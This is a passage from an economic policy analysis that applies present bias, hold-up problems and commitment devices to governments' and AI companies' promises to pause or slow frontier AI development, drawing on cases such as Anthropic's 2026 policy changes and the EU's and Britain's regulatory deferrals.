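Before anyone builds, the halt is worthwhile, because it gives up a profit of 10 to avoid a harm of 12. Once the data centres exist, the 5 spent on them cannot be recovered whatever the government does. The halt would then give up the full 15 to avoid the same 12, so the government allows the training. The companies can predict this and expect a profit of 10, so they build, and the announcement achieves nothing. Even if they are unsure, building pays as long as they put the chance of enforcement below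 two thirds.

Ignoring money already spent is normally good advice, and here it leads the government to give way.

The outcome is less certain when each company must guess what the others will do. Suppose five companies can each build for 1 and earn 3, and the harm is 12 if even one of them trains a model. The government would halt a company that built alone, since 3 is less than 12, but it would not halt all five, since together they would earn 15. Each company therefore builds if it expects the others to build, and stays out if it expects them to stay out. An announcement could work here if it convinced each company that the others would hold back.

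Something similar happened at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in the 1990s. The Dutch government set an annual noise quota, and the airport scheduled so many flights that it used up the quota by October, according to Dijkstra (2002), in *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy*. Complying would have meant closing the airport for the rest of the year, so the government tolerated the violation. In Dijkstra's model, a firm that expects the government to set its output limit after the firm invests will build more capacity than is best for society, because extra capacity gives the government a reason to set a looser limit.

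Companies can also win leniency by failing to prepare. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, cite the American Clean Air Act of 1970, whose standards the government repeatedly delayed. Congress weakened and postponed the standards in 1977 after industry claimed they would shut down factories. The European Union also delayed its high-risk AI rules, but the Commission blamed unfinished technical standards, and nothing in the record shows that companies held back their preparations to force a delay.

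How well the game fits AI depends on what else the data centres can be used for. If companies could still earn 4 from them during a halt, for instance by running existing models for customers, enforcing the halt would sacrifice only 11, and the government would go through with it. Companies would foresee this and would not build data centres for the forbidden models. The promise fails only if the data centres would earn less than 3 under a halt. Chips that train new models can usually run old ones, so a halt on training alone may be easier to enforce than the flood-plain example suggests.

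### A pause that nobody expects to end

A promise to lift a pause can fail for the same reason. A government might pause AI development and promise to lift the pause once developers complete some safety work. When they have done so, the government already has what it wanted and may prefer to keep the pause. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

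Suppose developers lose 3 by doing the safety work. The work makes models already in use safer, which is worth 6 to the public, and it reduces the expected harm from resuming development from 12 to 11. Resuming is worth 10 to the developers. If the government keeps its promise to lift the pause once the work is done, society gains 6 − 3 + 10 − 11 = 2. But after the work is done, lifting the pause would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 11, so the government leaves it in place. Developers who expect this do not do the work, and society gains nothing. If the work reduced the expected harm to less than 10, the government would want to lift the pause anyway, and developers could trust the promise.

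*Pandemic Lockdown* (Moser and Yared, 2021) describes this failure in a model of COVID-19 policy. Firms must pay for stock, maintenance and staff before they know how strict the next lockdown will be. The government would like to promise them a mild one, but once they have spent the money, it has less reason to keep the lockdown mild. Firms expect this and invest too little. In a version of the model with realistic numbers, the government's inability to commit made lockdowns significantly more severe than was best for society. Moser and Yared mention New York's stay-at-home order of March 2020, which the governor first scheduled to end on April 19, then extended to April 29 and again to May 15. Extensions can also reflect new information about the disease.

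The same doubt applies to proposals for an AI pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledged that a pause needs agreed conditions for starting and ending, and someone to judge whether they have been met. Hahn, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026), objected that the company had proposed none of these, and asked how much progress in safety research would be enough for development to resume. Developers would need to know this when deciding whether to pay for the research.

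### How this differs from present bias

A present-biased planner can break a promise even if nobody else knows about it. With a β of 0.7, it rejects the original pause when the day comes to start it, whether or not any company has built a data centre. The government in the game, by contrast, abandons the pause only because companies have built data centres, which they did because they expected it to abandon the pause.

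Present bias causes a reversal only when the cost is immediate and the benefit comes later. The government in the game, however, compares 15 with 12 and would make the same choice even if the cost and the benefit arrived in the same week.

In the original example, the pause survives if people are patient enough that β is above about 0.83. Patience does not help in the game, because the promise fails even when β is 1 and there is no present bias.

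Present bias and the companies' investment can together defeat a promise that neither would defeat alone. Suppose the harm in the game is 16 instead of 12 and arrives later than the profits. A government without present bias would enforce the halt even after companies had built, because the harm of 16 exceeds the halt's cost of 15, so the companies would not build. A government with a β of 0.7 values avoiding the harm at 11.2, which justifies a halt costing 10 before anyone builds but not one costing 15 afterwards.

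Present bias can also prevent the opposite failure, in which a government keeps a pause it promised to lift. In the safety-work example, a government with a β of 0.7 would count the later harm of 11 as 7.7, less than the immediate gain of 10 from resuming. It would therefore lift the pause as promised, which would give developers a reason to do the safety work. Moser and Yared likewise note that political pressure for quick economic gains would counteract the excessive lockdowns in their model.

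### Reputation, rules and earlier action

A government that expects to make many such promises may keep one at a loss so that companies believe the next. Suppose the game repeats at every threshold. If the government enforces a halt once, companies believe it from then on and never build. If it gives way once, they always build. Enforcing after companies have built costs society 3 more than giving way, but saves 2 at each later threshold. It is worthwhile if

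2δ/(1 − δ) > 3

which requires δ to be above 0.6. Patience therefore does help when there is a reputation to protect. The same formula applies if the government is perfectly patient but unsure whether another threshold will follow, in which case the chance of another must be above 60 per cent each time.

But reputation is less reliable than a rule. If everyone knew which threshold was the last, the government would have no reason to enforce the halt there. It would then have no reputation to protect at the threshold before that, and so on back to the first, as happened with the sophisticated planner in the model-release example. It helps that nobody knows how many AI thresholds remain, but a new government may not inherit its predecessor's reputation. A catastrophe at the first threshold could also mean there are no later ones where a good reputation would be useful.

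Kydland and Prescott preferred rules, and wanted them simple enough that everyone would notice a departure. They suggested that changes to the rules might take effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to adjust policy to current conditions. AI could reach a new threshold well within that time.

A rule can respond to new evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that set out in advance how policymakers should respond to different circumstances. In the game, a rule could allow training if outside testers estimated the harm at less than 10. Under discretion, the harm the government will accept rises from 10 to 15 once companies have built. The rule would keep that limit at 10, so the policy could respond to evidence about the danger but not to how much companies had spent. Moser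 and Yared found that limits on future lockdowns improve welfare even when some relevant information cannot be written into the rule.

*The Value of Waiting*, published by the think tank AEI, argues for discretion in AI regulation. It compares a regulator's unused authority to a financial option, which is valuable because the holder can wait for new information before acting. This comparison can leave out a disadvantage of waiting suggested by the flood-plain argument, which is that companies may invest in the meantime to discourage the regulator from acting.

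Governments could also act before companies invest. The simplest remedy on the flood plain is a law against building there. The AI equivalent would be a limit on data centres intended for models above the threshold. But a company can say it is building for existing models, and may be telling the truth.

Another remedy is to charge companies for the harm. If they had to pay 12 to train the new models, they would earn only 3 from data centres that cost 5, and would not build them. The government would have no reason to waive the charge later, because the charge would not stop any training worth more than the harm. Dijkstra found that firms that expect such a tax tend to invest too little, since more investment can raise the tax rate. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Taxes may also fail when companies win leniency by not preparing. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*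 (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) showed that an emissions tax may not stop firms from using this tactic, whereas tradable permits can.

### Applications to AI regulation

Few economists have applied this reasoning to AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a commitment device, but one that binds companies to each other. In its model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Both would gain if each invested more in safety, but the second would profit by investing less than it had agreed to. A legal minimum prevents this, so both companies might welcome one. The paper does not address whether the government would enforce the minimum.

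Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that regulators first choose whether to release a new system immediately or test it, then use any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The second decision comes after the developer has paid to build the system, which is when the government in the game gives way.

The closest work is *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024). In their model, a company is less cautious than the regulator and learns more about the technology's dangers. They recommend letting the company develop the technology freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator raises or lowers as evidence arrives. They prove that when development proceeds in a finite number of steps, this is the only policy that gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company learns or wants, without requiring the regulator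 to commit to it in advance.

The regulator has no reason to abandon the policy at any stage. If the company stops before the limit, it has seen enough to worry it even though it is less cautious than the regulator, so the regulator would not want to offer easier terms to keep it going. If the company reaches the limit, it may be continuing only because nothing has gone wrong yet, and the regulator might stop if it knew what the company knows.

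This result is more hopeful than Kydland and Prescott's, but it uses a weaker test. Koh and Sanguanmoo require only that no other policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A regulator with firm views about which cases are likely might still want to change the policy. The company in their model also chooses only how far to develop the technology, and cannot first build data centres that make the limit more expensive to enforce.

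## Telling a preference reversal from new evidence and race pressure

When a government puts off a pause it had promised, outsiders can see the promise and the deferral but not the reasoning. At least five explanations fit. Officials may be present-biased, by temperament or because of elections. They may have learned that crossing the threshold is less dangerous than they thought. They may fear that a rival won't pause. Companies may have responded to the promise in ways that made the pause more costly, as in the flood-plain game. Or the officials may never have wanted a pause.

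The right remedy depends on why a government deferred the pause. A binding rule helps a present-biased government pause as it intended. The same rule would force a needless pause on a government that had learned the danger was small, and it would not reassure a government that feared a rival.

### A patient planner with a rival

Suppose the pause with a loss of 10 and a benefit of 12 brings that full benefit only if a rival pauses too. If the rival carries on, it creates much of the same danger, so the benefit falls to 4. A planner with β = δ = 1 values the pause at 12 − 10 = +2 if the rival will stop and at 4 − 10 = −6 if it won't. This planner has no present bias, yet it defers the pause when it expects the rival to continue.

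If the planner is unsure whether the rival will pause and puts the chance at q, the expected benefit of pausing is 4 + 8q, and the planner pauses only if q is above 75 per cent. Suppose it puts the chance at 92.5 per cent one period before the threshold and at 55 per cent on the day. It then values the pause at +1.4 in advance and −1.6 on the day, the same values as the present-biased planner in the original example.

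The patient planner would pause if it had proof that the rival had stopped. The planner with a β of 0.7 would still refuse, because it values the full benefit of 12 at only 8.4.

### Why timing is not enough

Heidhues and Strack (2021) proved in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that the timing of a single task cannot by itself establish present bias, although some economists have treated a rush to finish just before a deadline as a sign of it.

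In their model, a person can do a task once, in any of a fixed number of periods, and usually faces a penalty for missing the deadline. The payoff from doing the task varies at random, with the same odds in every period. The person knows those odds and the current payoff but not future ones. An outside analyst cannot see the payoffs but knows the exact probability that the person acts in each period, which is more than one could learn from real data.

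Even a person without present bias has a reason to wait in this model, because the task might be less trouble tomorrow. Economists call this the option value of waiting. It shrinks as the deadline approaches and fewer chances remain, so the likelihood that someone who has not yet acted will act rises or stays the same.

Heidhues and Strack then proved a converse. For any β and δ, and any pattern in which the chance of acting never falls, some set of odds for the payoffs would make a sophisticated person with that β and δ produce exactly that pattern. With minor restrictions, the same is true of a fully naive person. A lower β makes waiting more attractive, but different odds, which the analyst cannot see, can offset the effect.

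They illustrate this with a parking fine due within thirty days. One driver has a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.8, and the hassle of paying varies differently for each. The drivers' chances of paying on any given day, if they have not yet paid, differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, both have a chance of just over 73 per cent.

Guessing the odds can also mislead the analyst. In a second example, the person has a β of 1. The analyst knows δ and the average and spread of the payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Assuming any of four standard shapes gives an estimate of β between 0.56 and 0.82, so the analyst would find present bias in someone who has none.

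Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider note that the result applies to a fixed environment with a single deadline. AI policy has neither, but this mostly makes the analyst's job harder. Heidhues and Strack kept the odds constant to help the analyst, because odds that can change freely over time can explain any timing. Their proof also leaves out tasks that start to produce benefits only once they are done, and a pause may be closer to that kind of task. With such tasks, a present-biased person might reveal the bias by asking for an earlier deadline.

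Heidhues and Strack suggest collecting data that would help, by asking people in each period how much they value still being able to do the task later. That value falls quickly near the deadline if people are waiting for a better day, and more slowly if they are present-biased. In the second example, five periods of such answers would leave β anywhere between 0.82 and 1.28. Twenty periods would determine it closely if the analyst already knew δ, but a cabinet is unlikely to face twenty comparable decisions about a pause.

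### Asking in advance and again on the day

A more direct method is to ask people what they want in advance and ask again on the day, as Read and van Leeuwen did with snacks. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that this method can also fail if people learn something in between.

Across all the conditions in the snack study, about 50 per cent of participants chose a healthy snack in advance and about 20 per cent chose one on the day. Strack and Taubinsky show that people with no present bias could produce the same figures. In their example, people slightly prefer the unhealthy snack on four days out of five. On the fifth, they have overeaten and strongly prefer the healthy one. Those who don't know in advance how they will feel choose the healthy snack to be safe, and most of them later switch because the day turns out to be ordinary.

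A pause can work the same way. Suppose tests at the threshold will find a mild danger nine times out of ten and a severe danger one time in ten. A pause has a benefit of 2 if the danger is mild and 102 if it is severe, so the expected benefit is 12. A planner with a β of 1 deciding before the tests would choose to pause. If it could decide again after the tests, it would drop the pause nine times out of ten. Even a long record of broken promises may therefore involve no bias.

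Strack and Taubinsky prove that choices between two options rule out consistent preferences only if people prefer one option in advance and the other on the day, whatever they learn in between. Strack and Taubinsky know of no two-option experiment that found this pattern. The size of the bias is also hard to establish. In one of their examples, people plan to split a job equally between two dates, but on the first date they do 45 per cent of the job on average. The implied β ranges from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the analyst assumes they learned.

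The method works better when people can state their preferences in something whose value the news does not affect, such as money paid much later. If they have no present bias, the amount they would give up for an option in advance should equal the average amount they would give up for it on the day. In the original pause example, the planner with a β of 0.7 would give up 2 units of a later benefit to secure the pause in advance, but about 2.3 units to avoid it on the day. A planner with a β of 1 might also reject some pauses on the day, but its valuations would still average +2.

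### What each explanation predicts

Without such measurements, the circumstances of a deferral are the best available evidence. The predictions below are inferences from the models, and officials may have more than one motive.

| Explanation | News between promise and deferral | Has the threshold arrived? | Do the terms depend on rivals? | Demand for binding rules | Is the new date just ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
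| Present bias | None needed | Yes, or it is very close | No | Strong in advance if sophisticated, absent if naive | Yes, repeatedly, if naive |
| New evidence | Signs of a smaller danger or a costlier pause | Perhaps, but it no longer seems a good sign of danger | No | Only for rules that respond to evidence | Only if useful evidence is due then |
| Race pressure | Signs that rivals will carry on | Yes | Yes | For rules that also bind rivals | No, it depends on rivals |
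| Changed incentives | Companies have invested, or failed to prepare | Yes | No | Strong before companies respond, weak afterwards | Not necessarily |
| Insincere endorsement | None needed | Often too vague to tell | Only as an excuse | Little, except for rules unlikely to apply | Distant or missing |

Demand for binding rules seems to be the clearest sign of present bias, but it can have other causes. Heidhues and Strack note that, in the beta-delta model, anyone who pays to restrict their own later choices must be time-inconsistent. A government, however, might also want a rule to restrict its successors and rivals, or to stop companies from investing in the expectation that the government will give way. Strack and Taubinsky add that present-biased people may refuse a restriction to stay flexible, while others accept one by mistake.

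People may also ask for restrictions they don't need. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, paid students to alphabetize long lists of words and let some of them set their own binding deadlines. Many did, especially those who described themselves as less conscientious. The deadlines did not increase the number of tasks completed. When students had three tasks instead of one and no deadlines, the less conscientious ones did about as well as the others, so they needed deadlines less than their demand for them suggested.

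An insincere promise requires no change of preference. A government that values a pause at −2 at every date will still promise one if the announcement wins more support than the later retreat loses. Naive planners also make promises they don't keep, so we cannot tell the two apart from repeated promises alone. A naive planner would accept a small burden today to prepare for the pause, whereas an insincere one would avoid any burden that the public could not see.

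### Anthropic's change of policy

Race pressure, or more broadly the difficulty of acting alone, fits Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 best. The company did not list competitors among its reasons, but it separated the measures it would take regardless of others from those it recommended for the whole industry. It had recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, and it says it had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time those safeguards were needed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the competitive argument directly in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast.

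New evidence also played a part. In the same essay, Amodei said the company had repeatedly drawn lines in its policy that seemed important beforehand but "silly in retrospect". But Anthropic reported learning that its thresholds were hard to measure, not that the danger was smaller, and it had introduced safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Present bias is harder to rule out than the company's reasons suggest. Anthropic wrote the original policy partly to compel itself to treat safeguards as requirements, which is what a sophisticated planner would want. It then replaced hard commitments with public goals before the most expensive requirements applied. Because it acted before reaching the higher levels and did not promise to pause at the next one, the change does not look like a naive planner's repeated delay. But preparing for the higher levels would have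 cost money well before any model reached them, so some of that spending may already have been imminent.

### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's postponement of its high-risk rules could make sense without any present bias. Suppose complying brings a benefit of 12 and costs 13 without technical standards but 10 with them. A planner with a β of 1 would wait for the standards, as long as the delay caused a loss of less than 2. The EU also wrote new dates into law, which is evidence that it meant to apply the rules.

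The reason the standards were late is uncertain. If the people responsible for them put off the work, present bias could have caused the delay at that stage, leaving lawmakers with a real practical problem. The next deadline, in December 2027, will be more informative. If the standards are ready by then and lawmakers postpone the rules again, missing standards will no longer be a good explanation.

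### Britain's fear of losing access

The British case involves both a change of prime minister and dependence on foreign developers. The change cannot explain the first delay, which began under Starmer. Nor had ministers learned that the danger was small. In the week before Reynolds rejected a new law, the head of MI6 called for pre-release testing to become the norm. Constantin reported that the AI Security Institute had also found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

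Reynolds instead feared that developers would withhold their models from Britain. He argued that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. This resembles race pressure, except that Britain would lose a supplier rather than fall behind a rival. If the fear is sincere, ministers should support similar rules once the United States adopts them, because developers could no longer escape the rules by avoiding Britain. Burnham's plan to seek agreement through the G20 is consistent with that.

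However, Britain already depended on foreign models before Labour made its promise, although access may have become more valuable as the models improved. Ministers may also never have had a definite plan that they could reverse. In October 2026, Breese described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Reynolds did not name a later date for a law, so his decision looks more like abandoning the pledge than delaying it again.

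### Amodei's change in the other direction

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and called for slower progress in 2026. Present bias predicts the opposite order, in which someone supports a pause while it is far off and refuses it when it is due. Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face.

His January essay complicates this account. In it, he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going even if every democratic country slowed down, and he could not see how to persuade them to stop. The developments he cited in September make the danger look greater, but they do not show that rivals had become more willing to stop. In January he had already allowed for a slight slowdown if limits on chip exports gave democracies a lead. He may therefore have changed his mind more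 about how much slowing was necessary than about the race.

The downsides of slowing down are also still in the future, because the limits on progress depend on other companies and governments. Even a present-biased planner would support such limits now, so Amodei's support does not show how Anthropic would act when a limit was about to apply.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions come first. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and has not delayed its plans to go public. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. From outside, such revisions would look much like present bias. A limit that slowed every developer equally and preserved Anthropic's lead could help distinguish present bias from a desire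 to stay ahead. A company that mainly wanted to protect its lead might accept the limit, while a present-biased one would still resist once the lost revenue was immediate.

### Waiting for evidence, or using it to delay

New evidence can justify a deferral, but so can the hope of getting some, and that hope is harder to check. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding more proof can be a way to delay. They describe how industries used this tactic in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To show how similar the language is, they place a 2024 letter opposing an AI bill beside 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 article against climate action, and ask readers to guess which is which.

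They also argue that the available evidence is skewed. Developers choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a system can work well until it fails disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) takes the opposing view that policies involving a large commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues object that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that the paper did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they do not refute it, because waiting for information has value even for a planner with no stake in the outcome.

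The earlier example with mild and severe dangers shows how large that value can be. Pausing before the tests is worth 12 − 10 = 2 on average. If the planner waits for the results and pauses only if the danger is severe, the average value is 0.1 × (102 − 10) = 9.2. Waiting is therefore better if the delay causes an expected loss of less than 7.2.

That assumes the tests give a clear answer in time. If they do so with probability r, and the planner otherwise pauses at the next threshold without an answer, waiting is worthwhile only if the loss from delay is less than 7.2r. With a loss of 1 per threshold, the tests need at least a 14 per cent chance of settling the question. If most studies of dangerous abilities are as slow and ambiguous as Anthropic's laboratory trial, waiting for the next one is a poor reason to defer a pause. A planner with a β of 0.7 would rather wait than pause now even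 if the tests had no chance of settling the question, so it could ask for more evidence in good faith and still be procrastinating.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models and report incidents. A pause is closer to a substantive rule, and they concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone those. But they see the same limited understanding as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence with less burden.

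This suggests testing officials who say they are waiting to learn more by checking whether they also require developers to supply the information. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues credited Britain with only one of fifteen measures for gathering evidence, which was having an AI institute. Reynolds later opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release. But Smith reads the government's amendment to the cyber security bill as letting ministers order tests in particular cases. If that is right, Britain was seeking some power to gather evidence while refusing to require evidence from every developer.

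## Partial naivete and the low demand for binding commitments

A government that expects to be tempted to defer a pause can set a penalty in advance that makes deferring unattractive. To choose the right penalty, it has to predict how strong the temptation will be. A partially naive planner underestimates the temptation because it believes its beta is β̂, which is higher than the true β. It still expects some temptation, so it wants a commitment device (an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive), but it chooses one that is too weak.

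### A penalty that is too small

Suppose the pause has an immediate cost of 10 and a benefit of 12 a period later, and a government that defers it must pay a penalty the same day. With a β of 0.7, the pause is worth 8.4 − 10 = −1.6 on the day, so the government pauses only if the penalty is at least 1.6. A planner with a β̂ of 0.8 expects the pause to be worth 9.6 − 10 = −0.4 and thinks a penalty of 0.4 will be enough. When the threshold arrives, the planner would lose 1.6 by pausing but only 0.4 by deferring, so it defers and pays the penalty.

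| Believed β̂ (true β is 0.7) | Penalty the planner chooses | What it does on the day | Result in the long-run view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | Pauses | +2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Defers and pays | −0.4 |
| Above 0.833 | None | Defers | 0 |

The partially naive planner does worse than the fully naive one because both fail to pause, but only the partially naive planner incurs a penalty. Its loss is largest when its misjudgement is smallest. A planner with a β̂ of 0.71 sets a penalty of 1.48, defers anyway, and incurs the penalty.

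John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, proved the same result for people who set their own penalty for missing a savings payment. In John's model, an emergency may leave them unable to save, and they must still pay the penalty, so a larger penalty costs more on average. They therefore choose the smallest penalty they think will work, and any overestimate of β makes it too small.

An outsider can help by requiring a high enough minimum penalty. If the minimum were 1.6, the planner with a β̂ of 0.8 would pause. If it were 1, the planner would still accept it and defer, losing 1 instead of 0.4.

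Weak penalties help planners whose bias is mild. A penalty of 0.4 is enough to prevent deferral by anyone whose true β is at least 0.8, and planners whose true β is between 0.8 and 0.833 would have deferred without it.

Partial naivete can also bring back endless delay. In the repeated example, where each missed threshold adds a loss of 1, a sophisticated planner with a β of 0.7 tolerates a delay of up to four thresholds and then pauses. If the planner instead has a β̂ of 0.75, it expects its later selves to tolerate a delay of only three, because 0.75 × 13 is 9.75, less than the loss of 10 from pausing immediately, while 0.75 × 14 is 10.5. At any threshold, it therefore expects a pause within the next four. Its present self accepts a delay of four, so it waits, and it does the same at every later threshold. By this reasoning, which follows O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination*,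 the planner never pauses if its β̂ is above about 0.714.

### Savings accounts, smoking and doctor visits

Economists have offered real commitments to thousands of people, and the results look more like the middle row of the table than the first. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they chose. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction. Of those clients, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a preference reversal were more likely to accept.

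After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in a control group. But John points out that half of the people who opened an account never made another deposit. Of the 62 who had locked their money until they reached a chosen amount, only six reached it within the year.

John's own experiment, also in the Philippines, tested a stricter commitment on 913 people. Half could open an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for missing them. Clients chose the penalty, which went to charity. About 27 per cent accepted, and average bank savings in the group offered the account rose by 429 pesos, about $10, relative to the control group. But 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

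More than half of the defaults came immediately after clients opened the account, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. John thinks bad luck, which could also make people default, would not produce that pattern. John measured awareness by combining people's inconsistent choices with their own reports of temptation. Among people whose choices were similarly inconsistent, those who were more aware were less likely to open the account. The more aware people who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less, as the theory predicts, although the measure of awareness is only a proxy.

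In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2017) describe offering commitment contracts to people with high blood pressure in India to encourage them to see a doctor. The sample was 1,725 adults in rural Punjab, according to J-PAL, a network of development economists. Some of the contracts were popular, but the published version reports no effect on visits. About 14 per cent of patients accepted an offer to pay for visits in advance, and only about a third of those patients attended any of the prepaid visits. Bai and colleagues concluded that many people knew they needed some commitment but were too optimistic about how strong it had to be. They warn that such contracts may leave people worse off.

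John's review of other experiments found similar results. Giné and colleagues offered Filipino smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 per cent signed up, and two thirds of those failed the test. Even so, the offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation whose staff in the Philippines worked on John's study, concluded from the review that failure to follow through is the norm.

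The main exception in the review is a study of data entry workers by Kaur and colleagues. Workers could choose a contract that halved their day's pay if they missed a target they had set themselves. They chose it 36 per cent of the time and met the target 97 per cent of the time. John notes that the researchers had fixed a large penalty and the workers set cautious targets. If these results carry over to AI policy, a modest slowdown with a severe penalty should be more reliable than an ambitious one with a mild penalty.

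### What choosing a commitment reveals

Accepting a commitment may not show that someone knows about their bias. Carrera and colleagues tested this with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). Many accepted contracts that penalised them for going to the gym too rarely, and those contracts increased attendance. But about half of the people who accepted one also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often. Someone who wants help exercising more has no use for the second contract, so many people probably accepted without a clear idea of what the contracts were worth to them.

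Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between accepting a contract and either actual or perceived present bias. Demand for the contracts fell when people received information that made them more aware of their inconsistency. Everyday purchases can be similarly hard to interpret. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that people who buy snacks in small, expensive packets may be rationing themselves, or may wrongly predict each time that they will not want more.

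A more direct way to measure β̂ is to ask people what they will do and then watch what they do. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin paid participants to transcribe blurry foreign letters. Participants planned how much work to do on later dates, predicted how much they would choose when each date came, and then chose. Their choices implied an average β of about 0.83, but they predicted those choices almost as if β were 1. A planner with those values would see no need for a penalty in the pause example, and its true β would be almost exactly at the point where the pause fails.

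### Why the aware may also refuse

Naivete explains why many people do not ask for commitments, but some people who know their bias refuse them too. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question why markets offer so few pure commitments and why people will usually pay so little for them, even in experiments designed to detect the demand. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), Laibson argued that people demand commitment only when they foresee their bias, the commitment is cheap, and they have little need to adapt to events, which is a fairly special combination.

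Present bias weakens the demand for binding laws that would counteract it, because even a modest political effort now can outweigh the discounted benefit of a pause. One period before the threshold, a sophisticated planner with a β of 0.7 values the pause at +1.4. If passing a binding law would take political effort valued at 1.5 now, the planner refuses, although the law would bring a long-run gain of 2.

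It also gives the planner a reason to delay the remedy. Suppose the law costs only 1 to pass. Two periods before the threshold, passing it immediately costs 1, while passing it next period seems to cost 0.7. The planner therefore waits until the last date on which the law could still take effect. If the threshold arrives earlier than expected, the law will not be in place.

In John's model, the people with the strongest bias may be right to refuse commitment. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an emergency will make the pause impossible, and the government must still pay the penalty. A planner with a β of 0.5 needs a penalty of 4 to make itself pause. The expected loss from that penalty is 1.6, which exceeds the pause's expected gain of 1.2, so a planner who knows its β will decline. A planner with the same β but a β̂ of 0.8 believes a penalty of 0.4 is enough, expects to lose only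 0.16, and accepts. Demand for commitment can therefore be highest among planners who will not keep their commitments.

### Whether governments know themselves better

None of these experiments measured the β̂ of a government. Participants chose alone, often within a single visit from a bank employee, and many had never used a similar contract. A legislature has staff who can look up what happened last time, and opponents who will read an old promise aloud in a debate. Both should make it harder for a government to believe that it will find the next pause easy.

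The record of past deferrals corrects β̂ only if officials recognize a general tendency to defer. Each deferral from 2023 to 2026 came with its own explanation, such as missing standards or access to foreign models. Officials who believe those explanations can remember every deferral accurately and still not see the tendency. Opponents have an interest in calling any delay a failure of nerve, so ministers have a reason to ignore the accusation even when it is right.

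John suggests that people might learn from experience whether they can save unaided without learning how they behave under a penalty. Similarly, a government that has broken several unenforced promises knows that it needs a penalty but has little evidence about how large the penalty should be. New ministers may also blame the broken promises on their predecessors' weakness.

Another difference is that John's clients paid their own penalties, whereas ministers may expect their successors to pay. Such ministers have less reason to keep a penalty small, and might set one that is more than sufficient. But a legislature can often cancel a penalty before anyone pays it. If officials on the day think there is only a 50% chance that the government will enforce it, a penalty of 3.2 deters them no more than a certain penalty of 1.6.

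A weak commitment can also harm a government in a way it would not harm a saver, because demand for a stronger law may fall if a law with a small penalty persuades the public that the government has dealt with the problem. The experiments on individuals do not test this, but the risk is another reason to ask whether a proposed penalty is large enough before welcoming it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

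In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In the same essay, he suggested that a law should begin with a much longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities, and that a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Both waiting periods are meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

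The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated what each would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

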